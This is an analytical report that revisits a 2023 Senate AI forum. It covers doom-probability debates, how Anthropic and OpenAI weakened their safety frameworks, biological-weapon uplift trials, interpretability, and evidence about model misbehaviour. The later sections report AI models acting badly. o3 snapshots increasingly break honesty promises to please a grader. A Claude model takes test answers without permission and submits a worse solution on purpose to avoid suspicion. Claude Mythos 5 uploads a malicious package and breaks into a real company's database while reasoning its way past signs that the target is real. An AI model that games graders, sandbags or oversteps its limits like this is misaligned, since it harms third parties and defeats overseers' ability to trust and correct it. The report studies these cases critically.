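Bell told Miller that one of the most contentious topics at the forum was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. There was less dispute about whether AGI was possible, and many attendees expected it very soon. According to Bell, many argued that tackling near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. He gave discrimination and disinformation as examples of harms that might "snowball into existential, large-scale risks".

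Bell's remarks to Miller and Fidutam's statement gave little detail about how this would happen, but Russell described one possible route. If hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every day, and the chatbots' answers happen to favour a certain view, public opinion could gradually shift. Americans might become more hostile to China, for example, making nuclear war more likely "for no good reason". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise suggests ways that existing kinds of AI could increase dangers from other sources. The paper does not weigh these effects against AI's benefits, so it cannot show whether AI makes those dangers worse overall.

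A harm can snowball only if it grows faster than people respond. Early in 2024, voters received calls in a faked version of President Biden's voice, which its maker claimed to have created in less than half an hour. Pindrop helped to identify the fake. Biometric Update described the calls as the first major attempt to suppress votes with AI and reported that they prompted a wave of state legislation. An obvious abuse like this can lead to new laws quickly. Bell's argument is more convincing for harms like a slow drift in opinion, which is harder to notice and to blame on anyone.

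### Criticism of the question about doom

Together with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, Bender and Hanna read out Miller's account of the forum on their podcast. Bender called p(doom) a "completely made up number" and compared the discussion to "a sophomore dorm room conversation in the Senate". She wanted legislators to focus on labour rights, privacy, and how companies should test their automated systems and disclose how well they perform. She was frustrated that Russell, who had objected to Schumer's question, still took the danger seriously. She also suggested replacing the phrase "threats from AI" with wording about what corporations do, to keep attention on the people responsible.

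Hanna joked that she would rather discuss "the probability of Hell", which she put at 100%. Hendrix thought lawmakers should ask big questions about where society is going, and he wished there were a transcript, but he agreed that the strange terminology was not very helpful. He preferred another Senate hearing that autumn on the philosophy of AI because it had focused more on current problems, such as those affecting workers.

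Bender was right that the numbers were unreliable, since the survey results changed with the wording of the questions. But their unreliability is not evidence that the danger is absent. Her demand was also closer to Russell's than her criticism suggests, since both wanted companies to show that their systems worked properly.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) offers a more direct reason for doubt, arguing that sixty years without AI that improves itself or strategically works against people, alongside large present harms, should make everyone more sceptical of a catastrophe soon. How much more sceptical depends on how likely it was that no such AI would appear in those years if the danger were real. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. They also think early AI was so weak that, even if the danger was real, there was a 95% chance of seeing no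 such AI by 2025. Their 20% should then fall only to about 19%.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, while others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but had small and inconsistent effects on their views of immediate harms.

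| View of immediate harms | First measured | Third study, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance. It is the only hint of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, which fits Haven's claim about what Americans care about.

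However, the experiments tested members of the public, who can worry about two things at once, whereas a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in politics and business that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, and found the claim "largely unsupported". For example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, and Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These are only a few examples, and the order did not last. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake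 in the answer. The researchers accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may help with discrimination but do little about loss of control.

The Senate's schedule gives little support to the idea that doomsday scenarios distracted senators from present harms. Schumer's list of forum topics also included work, privacy and copyright. Three weeks before the eighth forum, the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a public hearing on AI scams (*Modern Scams*, 2023). But senators can discuss a harm without legislating on it, and the schedule doesn't show which bills they might have written in the time spent on the eighth forum.

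Talking about present harms may also be a better way to win public support for action on larger ones. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a November 2025 paper from the think tank CFG, concludes that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, while concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as disruption to jobs. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about the problems on Haven's list.

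## The view that specific dangers should be measured, starting with biological weapons

Haven wanted government inspectors who could test AI systems. Kaplan and Mądry worked for companies that already tested their own systems. Mądry wanted to take the discussion of catastrophe "beyond hypothetical scenarios" and base it on measurements and forecasts. Kaplan wrote twice that the systems available at the time posed no imminent concern, but he thought people should prepare for the more powerful ones that would follow.

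He expected those systems because of "scaling laws", which several of Anthropic's founders had worked out in 2019. They found that a model improves predictably as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, yet training one still cost far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so there was ample room for that growth to continue. Kaplan thought it might be tricky to keep such systems safe once they were nearly as intelligent and as aware of their surroundings as their designers. He also conceded that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong, and that making AI safe might be easy.

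A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform overall, but not exactly what it will be able to do. Anthropic had studied how models with predictable overall performance can unexpectedly gain new abilities, some of which could be misused. This unpredictability is the best argument for testing each new model for specific dangers.

Kaplan added that researchers can study the worst problems only in models close to human level, so a company that cares about safety has to build such models. He admitted that this could speed up the technology he was worried about. The argument also favors the commercial interests of a company that sells these models.

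### The promises of 2023

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Kaplan divided into deliberate misuse, such as terrorists making a biological weapon, and destruction caused by models acting against their designers' intentions. Anthropic loosely modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It committed itself to stricter security and stricter proof of safety for models with more dangerous abilities. The company described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined.

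Kaplan wrote that if Anthropic lacked the safeguards for a model's level of danger, its policy "implicitly" required it to pause the training of more powerful models until it had them. This would apply, for example, if tests showed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. He thought the rule would give Anthropic a commercial reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would let it continue training. He hoped that other laboratories would adopt similar rules and that governments could use them as a prototype for regulation.

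OpenAI was still writing its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework. Mądry's team would begin with four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would also look for dangers nobody had thought of yet. Mądry promised thresholds that would trigger changes in how OpenAI secured, developed and released its models, but did not name any in his statement. He mentioned a new internal body to "inform safety decisions", without saying who would make them.

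OpenAI published the first version later that month. The company said that under this version it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

### Which promises survived

| Promise or plan in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will add stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous | Kept so far; it turned on the third level in May 2025 |
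| Anthropic will test its models at least every three months, using tests chosen in advance | Changed in October 2024 to up to six months, with no fixed list of tests |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026 and replaced with narrower commitments |
| OpenAI will publish a framework with thresholds | Kept in December 2023 |
| OpenAI will track four areas of risk | Changed in April 2025 to three |
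| OpenAI will release nothing above "medium" risk | Dropped in April 2025 |
| OpenAI will have a dedicated Preparedness team | Disputed since August 2026 |

The most important promise Anthropic dropped was its commitment to pause. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, states that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

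Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the highest security requirements alone, since stopping the most capable states from stealing a model would probably require help from national security agencies. Semafor reports that an executive also told TIME that making promises alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

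Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The commitment does not cover the case where a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, which is when the pressure to carry on would be greatest and the old promise would have mattered most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

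Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it was just as true when the company made the promise in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety promises.

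OpenAI loosened its rules earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracks persuasion or nuclear and radiological threats. Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. So both companies now tie their caution to what their competitors do.

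Under the framework, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated a model called Astra as the company's first to reach the "Critical" threshold and required stronger safeguards for it. The danger was in cybersecurity rather than biology. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework because of what its models could now do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

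Accounts differ on whether Mądry's former team still exists. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different dangers.

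### Companies that grade themselves

Under both frameworks, the company that wants to sell a model also chooses the tests, runs them, decides what counts as a pass and can rewrite the rules. As Bengio had pointed out, even an honest developer has money at stake. Most of the important cases are doubtful, so a company can favour itself without cheating by resolving them its own way.

The history of the frameworks gives this objection some support. In the month Anthropic turned on its third-level safeguards, it also stopped requiring them to withstand theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing a model. That may be a good reason, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it. A critic of the second version of OpenAI's framework complained, in *OpenAI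 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for its safeguards against misuse.

There is evidence on the other side too. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, it added the safeguards anyway, though this had drawbacks for the company. Its new policy requires it to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. In February Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trial reviews.

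Governments have taken on a small part of this work. California, New York and the European Union now require or will soon require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. But Pannu (2025), in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, told a House subcommittee that no federal law required American companies to report the results of their safety tests.

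### What Casagrande's team found

The forum's papers treated biological weapons more concretely than any other danger. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, described work that his consultancy had been doing for AI developers since February. Anthropic had asked the consultancy to "red-team" its models, which means acting as an attacker to find out what a system will do.

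His team wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that might hold back someone trying to make and use a biological weapon. They put each question to the models at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes, and a few of the critical ones nearly always. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

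The team also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions and 10,000 repetitions. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that his study had happened at an unusual moment, because a year earlier he would probably have called the risk low, and a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already exist.

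Casagrande cautioned that correct answers do not prove that a model helps an attacker, who might find the same information with a search engine or in a library. To test this, his firm had worked with RAND, a research institute, on an experiment in which teams of researchers planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a leading language model and others had only the internet. The teams with a model planned the operational side of the attack significantly better, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the scientific side. He called the results preliminary because there were few teams.

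RAND later reported no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research. The operational advantage Casagrande described was apparently too small or too uncertain to change the overall result. He had already warned that nobody had done a large enough comparison to measure how much the models would help. He was "surprised and dismayed" by what they could do, but thought that developers acting together could build in safety before the models became truly useful to an attacker.

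### Titus and the missing baseline

Alexander Titus had led biotechnology strategy at the Department of Defense and sat with Senator Young on a national commission on biotechnology. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* (2023), he accepted that AI might make it easier to create a biological weapon, but wanted to know how much easier. Whenever he met people who were red-teaming a model, he asked how much of its output was already on the internet. To his knowledge, nobody had made that comparison, but Casagrande's statement for the same meeting described a small one.

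Titus also thought Congress should treat two kinds of AI differently. A chatbot spreads existing knowledge to more people, while a biological design tool, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, helps specialists engineer something new. A rule written for one might do nothing about the other. He would count it as evidence of danger if a design tool produced a pathogen with a useful trait not seen in nature, confirmed by experiment.

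Part of that has since happened. Pannu told the House subcommittee in December 2025 that researchers had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that the viruses worked in the laboratory. Their developers and other researchers claimed that some had improved fitness. These viruses do not infect people, so they do not meet Titus's test, but they make meeting it look less remote. Pannu also warned that developers were often releasing biological models without basic safety assessments, and that these models had received less attention than chatbots.

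Titus also worried that fear would lead Congress to restrict AI in biology without good reason. People would then die for lack of drugs that nobody had developed, and go hungry because food production had stalled. He called this a doomsday scenario that the public discussion left out. AI might also help researchers respond quickly to a new disease. He therefore wanted economists, ethicists, doctors and patients to join AI developers and biosecurity experts in weighing any restriction. He also wanted tighter screening by companies that make DNA to order, because a design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone produces it.

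### Laboratory work as the obstacle

Ng thought that advice would do little to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. ChatGPT gives sensible advice on how to win an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one remains very hard. Making and spreading a biological weapon takes laboratory work and many separate steps, and most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think it would be hard even with AI.

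He also proposed an early warning sign. AI will probably let rich pharmaceutical companies create many new cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a poor terrorist group design highly capable organisms. If those cures have not arrived, the weapons are probably not close.

Ng's warning is appealing because the cures would be hard to miss, but it has two weaknesses. First, companies spend years proving in clinical trials that a cure is safe and effective, while a weapon needs no approval, so the cures could arrive after the danger. Second, an attacker may not need to invent anything. Anthropic's current policy has one threshold for AI that helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and another for AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Ng's warning might work for new weapons, because inventing drugs and inventing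 pathogens take some of the same skills, but it would not work for copying an existing germ.

AI has shown some early signs of speeding up laboratory science. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to improve a standard method for copying DNA, making it 79 times more efficient over several rounds of experiments. This is a better laboratory technique rather than a cure, so by Ng's test it is not yet cause for alarm.

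### The evidence since the forum

Early comparisons of AI with the internet supported the sceptics. According to the review, an OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 made plans for creating a biological threat at most slightly more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models' knowledge of biology has improved greatly since, as Casagrande had expected. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI.

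Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use leading AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

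The study was small, with ten people doing the written problems and 47 doing the programming ones, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its third-level protections, so the 90% figure is a weak test of those protections.

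The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a trial that ran from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Every participant had access to a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants received training only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology.

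Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was far from statistically significant. AI may have helped with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. AI was less useful for a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

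This result illustrates Ng's point about the Olympic medal well. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and when they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. Five beginners also completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI, so laboratory work, though a serious obstacle, can be overcome, at least by someone who already has a good laboratory.

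Machines may also take over some of the work that beginners find hard. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software, the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One of them, o4-mini, wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot successfully assemble DNA. An attacker using such equipment would need less manual skill, but would still have to get the equipment and materials unnoticed.

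Experts have been cautious about inferring a level of risk from these results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than fifty experts, including someone from Schumer's office. They broadly agreed that AI was changing the risk, but some stressed that biology still depends on practical knowledge that is hard to put into words. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models built in 2022.

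The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as high if a future trial instead found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their estimates of the biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts. Measurement therefore reduced disagreement, which eight weeks of argument had failed to do for the two groups in the 2023 project on extinction, though the question here was much narrower.

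Developers have mostly not waited for proof. Anthropic's third-level safeguards, introduced in May 2025, include separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason for the safeguards was the company's own trials, in which Claude gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Such trials had only about 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic has since written that it can no longer argue that the risk is low, because its models pass most of the quick tests, but that those tests don't show the risk is high either. It reports that some other companies have introduced similar filters.

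In November 2026, Reflection, a newer developer, instead compared its model with another company's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Titus wanted to compare AI with a world without it. The choice of comparison matters more than the trial's result, because if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, every model could look only slightly more dangerous while the total danger keeps growing.

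### Who was closer to right, and what would settle it

On present evidence, Ng was closer to right about what stops a beginner. Two years after the forum, nearly everyone in the best trial still failed at the laboratory work, with or without AI. Casagrande was right that the models' knowledge would improve quickly and that mistakes would become less of a problem, but he was probably too early in suggesting that models might be able to give an attacker real help by 2024. Titus was right about method, since the most informative studies compared AI with the internet.

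The evidence may not continue to favor Ng's position. The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable and can work on their own for long periods. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on the 6.6% success rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

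| If AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 13.2% (twice as high) | 320 |
| 19.8% (three times) | 100 |
| 33% (five times) | 30 |

With about 76 people in each group, the 2025 trial would very probably have detected the fivefold effect that worried the forecasters, but it could easily have missed a twofold one.

A trial that could settle the dispute would therefore need about 640 people, current models without their filters, and a harmless virus. Some participants should have AI agents and laboratory robots, because these are most likely to overcome the obstacle. The trial should also include people with some training in biology. Any mistake Ng and Casagrande made about beginners would hardly matter if AI gave much more help to a disappointed graduate student, who starts closer to success. The organisers should agree beforehand with developers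 and the government on how large an effect would warrant stricter safeguards, so that nobody can reinterpret the result afterwards.

The hardest part would be getting results quickly enough. Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial, complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. One solution would be a permanent trial that keeps recruiting, always gives some participants only the internet for comparison, and adds new models as they appear. Its results would still come months after each model's release, so developers would have to choose their safeguards before they knew whether they needed them.

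## Can developers understand and control their models?

Laboratory trials can measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, but not what goals it might pursue by itself or whether its developers could tell. Russell and Bourgon called the models black boxes, meaning that developers can see what goes in and out but cannot explain what happens in between. Kaplan agreed that understanding them was "a very difficult problem" but was optimistic that researchers could solve it, while Casado wrote that the industry had already solved it.

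Ng thought advanced systems were already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm, a view that did not depend on anyone examining their inner workings. He also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AI was very good at avoiding accidental harm, as opposed to harm that a skilled and malicious user causes deliberately.

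### Casado's claim that the problem was solved

Casado made the claim while defending open-source AI in his statement. He noted that supporters of safety rules often mention black boxes, and replied that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". He did not name the advances or cite any research.

His case for open source depended on this claim. He compared open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people checking each line of code for flaws. That can work for ordinary software, but a language model's weights are numbers, and someone who downloads them gets no code explaining what each one does. Outsiders can still run useful experiments on an open model, but they cannot read it the way they read a program.

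Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, used almost the same sentence in a November 2023 letter to President Biden and later in a submission to the UK Parliament, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* The letter set out the firm's concerns about Biden's executive order, and Press Herald reports that the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify signed it. So did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said that he had not proofread the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect".

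Researchers who study how models work internally objected strongly to the statement. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, said almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Nanda also called it "massively against the scientific consensus".

Casado has reportedly withdrawn the claim. Lovely's 2024 article says he retracted it several months earlier, and If Anyone Builds It reports that he admitted, when pressed, that it was untrue. Neither source quotes him, both oppose him on regulation, and they may be relying on the same Twitter exchange. The retraction was also incomplete, since Lovely found the claim still pinned to Casado's Twitter timeline months later. Casado and his firm did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. The copy of his statement on Schumer's website still contains the claim, and If Anyone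 Builds It reports no known correction to the American or British government. The forum's hosts do not seem to have relied on the claim, since their roadmap still mentioned "black boxes", in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Kaplan described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. He hoped it would eventually allow something like a code review, in which auditors would find whatever was unsafe in a model or give strong guarantees that it was safe. By late 2023, researchers had worked out some of the mechanisms that models use to memorise and copy text. Casado was right that there had been recent advances, but they were still far from making such a review possible.

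A demonstration from late 2024 gives an idea of how this research works. Many language models said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined the mistake in a small version of Meta's Llama, as If Anyone Builds It describes:

1. The researchers recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of the model, and trained another AI to summarise the results in English.
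2. They asked the model which number was bigger and looked at which parts became active.
3. Some of the most active parts were associated with the attacks of 11 September, with dates and with Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9.
4. They suppressed those parts, and the model gave the right answer.

The researchers found a cause of the mistake and confirmed that cause by removing it, which is much better evidence than the model's own explanation. But they explained only one mistake in a small model. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

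In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published a survey of the work still to be done, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its title is hard to reconcile with Casado's claim. Later that year, Amodei wrote that people were right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own AI systems, and that this lack of understanding was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He also saw a chance that researchers would succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

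Two of the leading teams have since lowered their aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) explained why his group had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to narrower problems where it could check its progress. One reason was that simple methods had beaten complex ones in Anthropic's work on whether a model can detect that it is being tested. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Because a complete account had proved difficult, the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

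Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, describes a tool that does this. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A trained network produces the translations, and it can make mistakes of its own.

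Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This requires no special tools, but Lindsey warns that it may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

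Kaplan's description of the problem has therefore proved the most accurate. The term "black box" is now a little too strong, but the goals that worried Russell and Bourgon are still largely hidden.

### Whether models learn to pursue reward

Bengio warned that an advanced system might adopt reward as a goal in itself, and that nobody could verify which goals training had produced. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, have since found a way to test part of his warning.

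A model that tries to do what people want is hard to tell apart from one that tries to get high scores, because the two behave identically whenever the scoring is good. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. They could not just tell the model what the grader rewarded, because capable models often recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and sided with the user.

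The researchers wrote two opposite sets of fictional documents, including news articles, memos and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same task and compared what they did. If each copy does what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is, to that extent, a "reward-seeker".

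Both sets of documents have to describe a conflict, because if they covered only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish the work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

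| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The odds of breaking a promise are the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it, so an 87% chance of breaking it gives odds of 87 to 13. Changing the documents about the grader doubled the odds for the earlier snapshot and multiplied them by 68 for the later one.

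The team also tested harmless programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later snapshots of the model were simply more influenced by any document they read.

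Højmark and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that others had trained to cheat on tests, the change was 86 points.

These results support the first half of Bengio's warning but not the second, that a system would take control from its operators to supply its own rewards. The method cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim. The researchers tested only programming tasks, and the snapshots were not the finished o3 that OpenAI sold. They could not rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents had favoured the grader.

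Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained a test's answers without permission. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Researchers also found internal activity that represented the grader in another Claude model, Fable 5. Suppressing this activity changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

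At the forum, Kaplan suggested teaching models to master individual steps instead of rewarding them for the final outcome. He thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. This approach would remove some of the incentive to cheat. However, someone or something would still have to grade the steps, and a model could learn to please that grader too.

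### What models did on the real internet

Ng put the chance that a leading AI system would go rogue with the goal of wiping out humanity below 1 in 1,000, partly because such systems know how people want them to behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. These incidents give reason to doubt that knowing how people want them to behave is enough to make AI systems behave that way.

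All four happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

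Mythos 5 wrote throughout the exercise that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents disclosed by then as closer to operational failures. Anthropic changed its view after further experiments, in which researchers restarted the model at different points in the exercise and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the task's history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

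Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning". The second fault it identified was recklessness, or persisting with a task even when that could do harm. Two other models behaved somewhat differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to go ahead.
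- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

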